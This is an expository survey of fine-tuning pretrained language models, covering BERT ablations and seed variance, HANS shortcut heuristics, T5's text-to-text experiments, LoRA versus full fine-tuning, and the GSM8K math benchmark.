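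BERT had a new pretraining task and about four times as much text as GPT-1. To separate the two effects, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right model of the same size on BERT's text. It scored 82.1% on MNLI, the same as GPT-1, which suggests that the extra text alone added little on that task. A masked-word model without the sentence-order task scored 83.9%. The gap between these two models was larger on MRPC (77.5% against 86.5%) and on SQuAD (77.8 against 87.9). The SQuAD comparison is a bit unfair, because a left-to-right model has to judge whether an answer starts at a word before it has read the next one. Adding an LSTM that reads in both directions on top raised the left-to-right model's SQuAD score to 84.9, still three points below the masked-word model.

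Models improved on GLUE so quickly that the benchmark soon stopped being useful. About a year after its release, they were scoring above non-experts, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) replaced it with *SuperGLUE*, a harder set of tasks. By then researchers treated the overall score as a general marker of progress, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes.

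### Fine-tuning against frozen features

Devlin and colleagues also tested how much of BERT's success depended on changing its weights. They compared a fine-tuned BERT-base with a frozen one whose outputs fed a new two-layer LSTM. Both were tested on CoNLL-2003, a task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in news text.

The fine-tuned model scored 96.4 on the development data. The frozen model scored 96.1 when the LSTM received the outputs of the top four layers, 94.9 with only the last layer, and 91.0 with only the input word vectors. Fine-tuning therefore gained just 0.3 points over the best frozen version. This agrees with the entailment results of Peters, Ruder and Smith, in which BERT did equally well fine-tuned or frozen. The practical advantage of fine-tuning was mostly simplicity, since the frozen version needed a second network and a choice of layers. Frozen features,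 however, can be computed once and reused in many experiments that each take little compute.

### The same recipe with different seeds

Devlin and colleagues noticed that BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they fine-tuned it several times on each and kept the run that did best on the development data. The runs differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the new layer's random starting weights and the shuffled order of the training examples.

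Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much scores varied across 2,100 fine-tuning runs of BERT-large. They did 625 runs on each of three small datasets (MRPC, RTE and CoLA) and 225 on the larger SST-2. The standard deviation between runs was 6 to 10 points on the small datasets and 0.3 points on SST-2. Some runs on the small datasets did only about as well as always giving the most common label. The new layer's starting weights and the order of the examples contributed about equally to the spread, even though the new layer has only 0.0006% of the model's parameters.

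The best of the 625 runs on RTE reached 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. On MRPC, the best run beat RoBERTa and XLNet, two newer models, but only because those models had not been run hundreds of times. A published lead of a few points on such datasets may therefore come only from running the model more times.

Part of that gain is luck with the particular test questions. RTE has only 277 validation questions, so seven points is about 19 answers, and Dodge and colleagues scored the best run on the same questions they used to pick it. But this luck doesn't explain all the differences between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC, and estimates how much their scores would vary with an unlimited supply of test questions. The standard deviation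 was 2.08 points for BERT-large and only 0.21 for BERT-base. Some BERT-large runs really were better than others, while picking the best BERT-base seed gained almost nothing.

Dodge and colleagues suggested a way to search with less computing time, since failing runs can often be identified early. With enough computing time for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan was to start 41, train each to 30%, and finish only the 11 most promising.

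### Why runs failed, and a remedy

Researchers had blamed the failures on catastrophic forgetting or on the small size of the datasets. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, tested both ideas. Failed models had lost much of their ability to fill in masked words, and most of the damage was in the top 10 or so of the 24 layers. But their training loss stayed near 0.693, which is −log(1/2), the loss from guessing between two labels, so they had not learned the new task either. Learning it therefore can't have made them forget the old one, and the forgetting was more likely a result of the failure than its cause.

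To test the effect of dataset size, they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples. Many more runs failed with the usual three epochs. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full dataset, the failures almost disappeared. Small datasets had led to more failures because three epochs on them meant fewer training steps.

In the failed runs, the gradients nearly vanished in the lower layers, so only the top of the network was learning. Mosbach and colleagues traced much of this to a detail in Devlin and colleagues' recipe. It used Adam, a standard method that scales each parameter's step by running averages of its recent gradients. These averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam normally includes a correction, which amounts to multiplying the learning rate α at step t by a factor:

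α_t = α · √(1 − β₂^t) / (1 − β₁^t)

With the usual β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the factor is 0.32 at step 1, 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. BERT's recipe left it out, which made the tenth step more than six times too large. Three epochs on RTE take only about 470 steps, so the factor would have mattered for the whole run. The recipe raised the learning rate gradually at the start, but this was not enough to prevent the failures.

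To fix this, they restored the correction, kept the learning rate at 0.00002 and trained for 20 epochs. They compared this recipe with the original over 25 random seeds.

| Dataset | Original: mean | Original: standard deviation | Original: best | Revised: mean | Revised: standard deviation | Revised: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
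| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

The typical run improved far more than the best one, which is what we would expect if the main effect was to prevent failed runs. The long training did not visibly reduce accuracy on held-out examples, even when the training loss had fallen to 0.00001. Runs with nearly the same training loss still differed noticeably in accuracy, so they had learned different things from the same data.

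### HANS: three shortcuts in the entailment task

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set that shows one such difference. HANS tests natural language inference, the task behind MNLI and RTE, in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him".

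McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MNLI were using three rules of thumb. Lexical overlap means answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. The subsequence rule does so when they occur there side by side and in the same order, and the constituent rule when they also form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. Each rule is a special case of the one before it. All three often give the right answer, but it is easy to write sentences that break them:

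| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

HANS uses 30 sentence patterns. For each rule, five patterns cover cases where it works and five cover cases where it fails. A program filled each pattern with common nouns and verbs to make 1,000 sentence pairs. Any of the nouns could sensibly go with any of the verbs, so a model could not answer by judging which event was more likely. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", and the second covers both "neutral" and "contradiction", so guessing would score 50%.

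The test covered four models trained on MNLI, including BERT-base. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its accuracy on HANS depended almost entirely on whether the rule gave the right answer:

| Rule | MNLI training pairs that fit the rule | MNLI training pairs that break it | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
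| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

The other three models did worse than BERT on the cases where the lexical overlap shortcut fails, getting only 1% or 2% right. On the simplest pattern, where the subject and object swap places ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"), BERT got none of the non-entailed pairs right. It did better on some other patterns, getting 39% right on one involving "and".

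People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but their mistakes differ from BERT's. Paid online participants got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. The online participants were about as accurate on entailed pairs (75%) as on non-entailed ones (77%), so they were not following the three rules.

BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed. Earlier work had found it good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the main problem was MNLI, which did too little to train the model to use that knowledge. The network's design also played some part, since a model that received each sentence's grammatical structure as input did better on cases where the subsequence and constituent shortcuts fail than two others trained on the same pairs.

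### Adding examples that break the rules

To test whether the training data was at fault, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs, about 8% of MNLI's size, built from the same 30 patterns as HANS. BERT then scored 100% in all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

Since the model had now seen every pattern, it might just have memorised them. To check, the researchers repeated the training with some patterns left out and tested on those. BERT did well on several, scoring 97% on non-entailed pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". But when the only passives in the added pairs were ones whose hypothesis followed, BERT scored 0% on passives whose hypothesis did not follow, and vice versa. It had apparently replaced the old shortcut with a new one, giving every passive sentence the same label.

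The added pairs also helped on an outside dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. Accuracy on its non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones, possibly because most HANS sentences are short. Counterexamples therefore help mainly on examples similar to them.

### Why the loss does not separate a shortcut from the rule

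The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the correct labels of the training examples. If one model follows the grammar and another counts shared words, but both give the same probabilities on every training pair, their losses are equal, however much their predictions differ on sentences outside the data. Which of the two models training produces therefore depends on factors other than the loss, such as what pretraining made easy to learn, the design of the network and chance.

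In MNLI the match is not perfect, because 261 pairs break the overlap rule. But the loss gives them very little weight. Of the 2,419 training pairs with full overlap, 89% have the label that the rule predicts. A model that looked only at overlap could give "entailment" a probability of 0.89 on all of them, at an average cost of

−0.89 · log 0.89 − 0.11 · log 0.11 ≈ 0.34

per pair. Averaged over all 392,702 training pairs, this comes to about 0.002. Learning the grammar perfectly would thus lower the overall loss by at most 0.002 on these pairs, while even guessing among three labels costs only 1.10 in total.

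The exceptions produce large gradients, since the gradient is strongest where the model is most wrong. But the model can fit about half of them without learning any grammar. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so the model can learn a second shortcut and answer "contradiction" whenever this happens.

The ordinary test set can't reveal the problem either. If exceptions are as rare there as in training, MNLI's development set of 9,815 pairs has about seven, and getting all seven wrong would lower the score by less than 0.1 points. Collecting more pairs the same way would not help, because the proportion of exceptions would stay the same.

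### A hundred copies of BERT

If several rules give equally low training loss, different runs should learn different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the new layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average.

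On HANS pairs that break the overlap rule, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. On pairs that swap the subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%. Accuracy varied less and stayed low on pairs that break the other two rules, reaching at most 14% for the subsequence rule and 24% for the constituent rule.

The 16% in the original HANS experiment came from a single run, and the 100 runs show that it was somewhat unlucky. The main finding still holds, since even the best run did barely better than guessing. All 100 runs learned MNLI equally well, so they had not failed as BERT-large sometimes did on small datasets. This also means that choosing the best seed on the usual development data would not have found the runs that made more use of grammar.

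*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) suggests that the copies that do better on the overlap pairs and those that do worse lie in separate basins, regions of low loss separated by higher loss. If so, more training on the same data is unlikely to move a copy out of the worse basin.

### Shortcuts in newer models

Small models still learn these shortcuts with ordinary fine-tuning. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base, fine-tuned this way on MNLI, scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the pairs that break the overlap rule. The paper's method searches for shortcuts in the training data and trains the model to depend on them less. It raised the score on those pairs to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by 0.9 points, but the results had a standard deviation of 19 points over three seeds.

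Researchers are still studying this question in larger fine-tuned models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) used HANS to look for the same weakness in Llama-2-7B, which is about 60 times the size of BERT-base, after fine-tuning it on MNLI. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS as its main measure of whether a model relies on shallow patterns.

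Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, took a different approach and deleted all the nouns from test pairs. A model that still labels such pairs correctly must be using something other than their full meaning. They measured how much of its lead over guessing each model kept:

R = 100 · (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT, was fine-tuned on MNLI and kept 72% of its lead, still getting about 73% of the pairs right. Seven much larger models, prompted without fine-tuning on the task, kept between 36% and 70%. Size made little difference for OLMo 3, which kept 68% with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion. On ANLI, for which people wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, the same systems kept only 14% to 29%.

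MNLI has been on the web for years, so the large models might have memorized it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore made 368 new pairs from text written after 1 September 2026. All the large models kept more of their lead on new pairs in MNLI's style than on new pairs without its cues, such as negation in contradictions. This advantage reversed when the researchers deleted the small grammatical words that carry those cues. This suggests that the advantage comes from the way people write such pairs rather than from memorization, and it means that a model can benefit from MNLI's cues without fine-tuning on MNLI.

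Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% of its lead on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, whereas every other system kept far more of its lead on MNLI than on ANLI. With the nouns in place, Grok scored higher on ANLI (77.9%) than on MNLI (71.8%). It answered only 400 questions per task, so its exact figures are rough.

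## T5 (2019): every task as text in and text out

T5 (Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer) is a family of pretrained models that Google released in October 2019. T5 takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, so the same network, loss and training procedure work for all of them. BERT needed a new output layer for each kind of task, and it could label a text or mark a span in it but not write a translation or a summary. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Colin Raffel, Noam Shazeer and their colleagues used T5's shared format to compare many ways of pretraining and fine-tuning, usually changing one part of the setup at a time.

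### One format for every task

Each input begins with a short prefix that names the task. For translation, the model reads "translate English to German: That is good." and learns to write "Das ist gut." For a summary, the prefix is "summarize:" and the target is the summary. For SQuAD, the model reads a question and a passage and writes out the answer, where BERT marked its start and end. The exact wording of the prefix made little difference. (Other developers later trained T5 models on full written instructions.)

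Classification works the same way, with the name of the class as the target. One input for MNLI, the entailment dataset, is "mnli premise: I hate pigeons. hypothesis: My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity." The target is the word "entailment", and the loss is summed over its tokens, as for any other target sequence.

Suppose "entailment" consists of the tokens "en", "tail" and "ment", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.99 and 0.99. The loss is then 0.223 + 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.243. Nearly all of it comes from the first token, where the model in effect chooses between the three labels. Under teacher forcing, the model always receives the correct "en" before it predicts "tail".

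T5's softmax covers a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens at every step, rather than only the three classes as BERT's did, so T5 could give an answer that isn't one of the classes, such as "hamburger". Raffel and colleagues would have counted such an answer as wrong, but never saw a trained model give one.

STS-B was harder to convert because its answers are numbers that rate the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5. Most of the human ratings were already in steps of 0.2, so the researchers rounded every rating to the nearest step and had the model write it as text. A rating of 2.57 became "2.6". Predicting a number became a choice among 21 text labels, from "1.0" to "5.0". The loss then doesn't depend on how far a wrong label is from the right one. If the right answer is "2.6", the model is penalized as much for putting probability on "3.6" as for putting it on "4.6". This did little harm in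 practice, since the largest T5 model set a new record on STS-B.

The format made some training data for pronoun tasks unusable. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the model has to write the noun that "they" refers to. Each example in one dataset, WSC, has a candidate noun labeled as right or wrong. When the candidate is wrong, the example doesn't include the right noun, so there is no target for the model to write. The researchers had to drop these examples, about half of WSC's training set.

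### The baseline model and C4

T5 has two stacks of transformer layers: an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the output from left to right. In the baseline model, each stack is about the size of BERT-base, and the two together have 220 million parameters.

T5's pretraining hides 15% of the tokens, as BERT's does, but T5 writes out the missing pieces as text. From "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", a program might remove "for inviting" and "last" and leave a different marker in each gap. The target text is the two missing pieces, each after its marker. Pretraining is therefore also a text-to-text task, with the same loss as fine-tuning.

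T5's pretraining text comes from C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), which the team made from a public archive of web pages crawled in April 2019. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. They discarded pages that had fewer than five sentences, a curly bracket (a sign of program code) or a word from a list of obscenities, and removed repeated passages and text that was not clearly English. About 750 gigabytes remained. They trained the baseline model on about 34 billion tokens of it, a quarter of the number used for BERT, without repeating any text.

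Fine-tuning ran for 262,144 steps on every task, with a constant learning rate of 0.001. The batches had room for about 17 billion tokens, half as many as in pretraining, so the model went through the smaller datasets many times. To limit the harm from overfitting, the researchers saved a copy of the model every 5,000 steps and reported results from the copy that scored best on the validation data. The scores in their comparisons come from the same validation data, so they are all slightly optimistic.

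### When pretraining helps

To measure what pretraining adds, Raffel and colleagues also trained the same network from random weights on each task, for the 262,144 steps used in fine-tuning. They pretrained and fine-tuned the baseline ten times to see how much its scores vary by chance. In the table, SuperGLUE is the harder successor to GLUE. The summaries are of news articles, and the summary and translation scores measure overlap with human-written texts.

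| Task | With pretraining | Without | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 83.28 | 66.22 | 0.24 |
| SuperGLUE | 71.36 | 53.04 | 0.42 |
| SQuAD (exact answers) | 80.88 | 50.31 | 0.34 |
| Summaries | 19.24 | 17.60 | 0.07 |
| English–German | 26.98 | 25.86 | 0.11 |
| English–French | 39.82 | 39.77 | 0.09 |
| English–Romanian | 27.65 | 24.04 | 0.11 |

Pretraining added 30 points on SQuAD but gave no measurable gain on English–French translation. The researchers suggest that the English–French dataset is so large that the model can learn what it needs from the labelled pairs alone. The size of the dataset does seem to matter more than the language of the pretraining text. C4 is in English, so the model learns neither French nor Romanian from it, but pretraining still added 3.6 points on English–Romanian, which has far fewer training pairs.

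Pretraining can also help when a task has many labeled examples. On MNLI, which has 392,000, the model scored 68.0% without pretraining and 84.2% with it. A likely reason is that pretraining helps most when the labels carry too little information for the model to learn the language as well as the task. Each MNLI label picks one of three options, which is at most 1.6 bits of information, while a French sentence gives the model a correct token to learn from at every position.

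Pretraining also helps more when its text resembles the task. When the researchers replaced C4 with Wikipedia and a collection of books, the SuperGLUE score rose from 71.36 to 73.24. Almost all of the gain came from MultiRC, a reading test that draws many of its passages from fiction, where the share of exactly right answers rose from 26% to 51%. Using unfiltered web text lowered every score, even though there was eight times as much of it. A model trained on the same 537 million tokens 64 times scored 82.87 on GLUE, close to the baseline, but one trained on the same 8 million tokens 4,096 times scored 76.34.

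### Adapters and gradual unfreezing

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so each task needs its own copy of the whole model. Adapter layers avoid this by training only small networks inserted after the existing feed-forward layers, plus a few scaling parameters. Each adapter reduces its input to d numbers and expands it again, so d controls how many parameters are trained. The parameter counts below follow from the baseline's 24 layers with a width of 768.

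| Method | Parameters trained | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 220 million | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 | 39.82 |
| Adapters, d = 32 | 1.2 million | 80.52 | 79.32 | 60.40 | 17.88 |
| Adapters, d = 512 | 19 million | 81.54 | 79.18 | 64.30 | 33.98 |
| Gradual unfreezing | all, by the end | 82.50 | 79.17 | 70.79 | 39.02 |

On SQuAD, adapters with about half a percent of the model's parameters came within 1.6 points of full fine-tuning. On English–French translation, they scored less than half as high as a network trained from scratch, because a few small layers had to add a new language to a fixed English network. Larger adapters narrowed the gaps, but even with d = 2,048, or about 75 million new parameters, the SuperGLUE score was only 68.61. ULMFiT's gradual unfreezing came much closer to full fine-tuning, and Raffel and colleagues thought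 a better schedule might improve it.

### Training on many tasks at once

Since every task has the same format, training one model on all of them only requires mixing the datasets. The difficulty is the proportions. If the program draws from each dataset in proportion to its size, the huge ones crowd out the rest, and if it draws equally from all, the model sees the small ones far too often. One compromise is to cap the sizes. With e_m examples in dataset m and a cap of K, the share of dataset m is

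r_m = min(e_m, K) / Σ_n min(e_n, K)

In a mixture of only C4, MNLI (392,000 examples) and RTE (2,500 examples), with a cap of 524,288, C4 supplies 57% of the training examples, MNLI 43% and RTE 0.3%. A further adjustment, called temperature, raises each share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives small datasets more weight.

The researchers trained the mixtures for as many steps as pretraining and fine-tuning took together.

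| Training | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | 83.28 | 80.88 | 71.36 | 39.82 |
| Mixture, equal shares | 76.13 | 76.51 | 63.37 | 34.31 |
| Mixture, capped sizes | 81.42 | 79.78 | 67.30 | 36.30 |
| Mixture, temperature T = 2 | 81.90 | 79.42 | 69.92 | 36.72 |
| Capped mixture, then fine-tuning | 83.11 | 80.26 | 71.03 | 39.80 |
| Mixture without the target task, then fine-tuning | 81.98 | 79.97 | 71.68 | 39.79 |
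| Labelled tasks only, then fine-tuning | 79.93 | 77.38 | 65.36 | 40.13 |

No mixture alone matched fine-tuning on each task separately, even though the researchers could pick a different checkpoint of the mixed model for each task. Fine-tuning the mixed model on a single task afterwards closed nearly all of the gap, even when the mixture had left that task out, so training on other tasks did not make the model much worse at learning a new one. Removing C4 from the mixture lowered scores on everything except translation, which fits the earlier result that English pretraining helps translation least.

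### Scaling to 11 billion parameters

Raffel and colleagues next asked how best to use four times as much computing power. On SuperGLUE, training the baseline four times as long raised the score from 71.4 to 74.7, and training a model four times as large for the original number of steps raised it to 78.0. Averaging the predictions of four separate models gave only 71.7, but it was the best option for translation into German.

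The T5 team pretrained its final models on about a trillion tokens, mixing labelled tasks into pretraining, and then fine-tuned them on each task. The models ranged from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The largest set new records on 18 of 24 tasks.

| Test | Best earlier result | T5, 220 million | T5, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 89.4 | 82.7 | 90.3 |
| SuperGLUE | 84.6 | 76.2 | 88.9 |
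| SQuAD (exact answers) | 90.1 | 85.4 | 91.3 |
| Summaries | 20.3 | 20.3 | 21.6 |
| English–German | 33.8 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| English–French | 43.8 | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| English–Romanian | 38.5 | 28.0 | 28.1 |

On SuperGLUE, the 11-billion-parameter model came within a point of the human score of 89.8. It beat people by a wide margin on two reading tests, which made the researchers suspect that the scoring favours machines. It scored 93.8% on a pronoun task and 94.8% on a cause-and-effect task, two small tests that people answer perfectly. On GLUE, it fell short of the best earlier systems on the paraphrase dataset MRPC, on QNLI and, by 0.1 points, on QQP accuracy.

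T5 set no record in translation. For Romanian, it scored more than ten points behind the best system, and increasing its parameters fiftyfold had raised the score by only 0.1. The best systems for these languages mostly used back-translation, in which a program translates text from the target language into English to create extra training pairs. The system with the German record also used a much larger training set. In their conclusion, the researchers said they were disappointed that English-only pretraining had not been enough to set a record.

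T5's success came from its training recipe as well as its size. Pretraining the 220-million-parameter baseline on a trillion tokens raised its GLUE validation score from 83.28 to 84.80, and the other changes to the recipe raised it to 85.97.

### LoRA: a smaller update to the same weights

Raffel and colleagues concluded that updating all the parameters worked best but used the most resources, and they called for methods that use fewer. The problem soon grew with the size of models. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and each fully fine-tuned copy takes up 350 gigabytes. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which stores a small correction for each task. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), LoRA has become the standard way to fine-tune large models.

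Most of a transformer's parameters sit in large matrices that multiply the vectors passing through the network. LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and learns an update in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k. The rank r is much smaller than d and k, and the constant α scales the update. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. The method is based on the hypothesis that adapting to a task changes W in only a few independent directions, which a low-rank product can express.

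In GPT-3, the matrices in question have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million parameters each. With r = 4, A and B together have

2 × 12,288 × 4 = 98,304

parameters, about one for every 1,500 in W. Hu and colleagues usually applied LoRA to two matrices per layer, those for the queries and values in the attention mechanism, through which tokens draw on one another. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so this makes 192 matrices and 192 × 98,304 ≈ 18.9 million parameters, about 0.01% of the model. The update for one task takes 35 megabytes. A hundred tasks then need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, where full copies would need 35 terabytes. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

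Adapters also save storage, but they add layers that the model must run in sequence. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2 with one short text at a time, they made the model 21% to 30% slower. With LoRA, one can add BA to W after training, so the model runs at its original speed.

On GPT-3, LoRA with 4.7 million trainable parameters scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, a difference within the noise. On MNLI, LoRA scored 91.7% and full fine-tuning 89.5%. The MNLI result may reflect a poorly tuned baseline, because training only the network's bias terms (constants added after each multiplication) also beat full fine-tuning, with 91.0%. Even rank 1 did nearly as well as higher ranks on both tasks. Hu and colleagues did not expect such low ranks to work everywhere, and thought retraining the whole model could well do better on a new language,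 for example. The adapter scores on English–French are consistent with this.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Later comparisons were less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several of them. On more than 100 tasks with the 220-million-parameter T5, LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning. The gap was wider on code and mathematics, where LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on instruction data but not in continued pretraining on large amounts of text. The review also points out that earlier reports of equal performance had used the same examples to choose the best checkpoint and to score it.

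Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) examined when LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. John Schulman and the company's researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on a dataset of instructions and one of reasoning traces, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss if it met two conditions.

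One condition is that LoRA is applied to all the layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. Applying it only to the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done, gave clearly worse results. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference, because attention-only LoRA with 250 million parameters did worse than feed-forward-only LoRA with 240 million.

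The other condition is that the update has enough capacity to store the information in the data. Low-rank runs followed the same curve as full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Earlier research suggests that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and text typically has a loss of about 1 bit per token. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank 1 gives 3 million parameters, enough to memorise roughly 6 million tokens, and rank 256 gives 700 million, enough for roughly 1.4 billion. A model can learn a skill without memorising every example, so it should need fewer parameters than this calculation implies. Limited capacity would also explain why rank 256 was enough for instruction data on Llama-2-7B but not for continued pretraining.

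LoRA also fell behind with large batches, and raising its rank did not help. This may matter little in practice, because both methods did best with small batches. A more important limitation is that the supervised experiments compared losses, not the quality of written answers, and a model's loss and accuracy do not always improve together.

Where LoRA matches full fine-tuning, it takes less computation. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to find the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA replaces the last N² with about 6Nr, where r is its rank. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA takes 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

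A poorly chosen learning rate can easily spoil such comparisons. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, in tests on 14 models. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 30% of 64 papers on proposed improvements to LoRA had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it for plain LoRA and nine variants, the best scores were all within one or two percent of each other. T5's adapters may also have been tested at a poor learning rate, because Raffel and colleagues describe only one fine-tuning rate, 0.001, and no separate search for adapters.

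## GSM8K (2021): fine-tuned models on grade-school mathematics

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in October 2021. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got about a third right after fine-tuning on thousands of worked solutions. OpenAI's researchers estimated that reaching 80% through fine-tuning alone would require a model tens of thousands of times larger.

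### One wrong step

A model makes a single decision when it judges sentiment or entailment. T5 also wrote translations and summaries, but one wrong word in a translation lowers an overlap score only slightly. A math word problem has one correct final number, and a mistake in any step usually makes the answer wrong.

One GSM8K problem describes a kennel with three German shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3. Together they eat 15 + 6 = 21 kilograms a day, so the correct weekly total is 147. The fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 left out the number of dogs. It correctly calculated 5 × 7 = 35 and 3 × 7 = 21, then added them and answered 56.

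If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances for each step, as Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, point out:

P = s_1 · s_2 · … · s_n

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 81% of two-step problems but only 43% of eight-step ones. It would have to get each step right 97% of the time to solve 80% of the eight-step problems.

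### How OpenAI made the dataset

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) describe how they built GSM8K. Freelancers wrote the first thousand problems, and workers at the data-labelling company Surge AI wrote the rest, sometimes starting from questions generated by GPT-3. The team measured how similar the problems were to one another and warned writers who reused a template, because a model could have learned the template instead of the reasoning.

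Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or dropped any with conflicting answers. In a second check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, so even a perfect solver might score only about 98%. The final set has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps and comes with a solution in ordinary language.

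GPT-3 often made arithmetic mistakes, so the researchers added marked calculations to the training solutions. When a fine-tuned model wrote such a calculation during testing, a calculator filled in the result.

### Solve rates and the first forecast

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 3, 6, 12 and 175 billion parameters for 20 epochs, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Each model wrote one solution per test problem, always choosing the most probable token. Larger models and larger training sets both gave better results. The 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 175-billion-parameter model solved 34.0%.

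The forecast assumes that every tenfold increase in model size adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 6 to 175 billion parameters, a 29-fold increase, added 13.4 points, or about 9 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 46 points to reach 80% would take five more tenfold increases, or about 2 × 10^16 parameters. Cobbe and colleagues estimated 10^16, about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3, and called the extrapolation naive. The effect of more data did not follow a straight line, but they thought the largest model would need at least a hundred times as many training problems, about 750,000, to reach 80%.

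### Training without the written steps

When the researchers trained the 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its solve rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. A likely reason is that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that writes "21 kilograms a day" can use that written result when it multiplies by seven, but a model that answers at once has to do the whole calculation before writing its first token.

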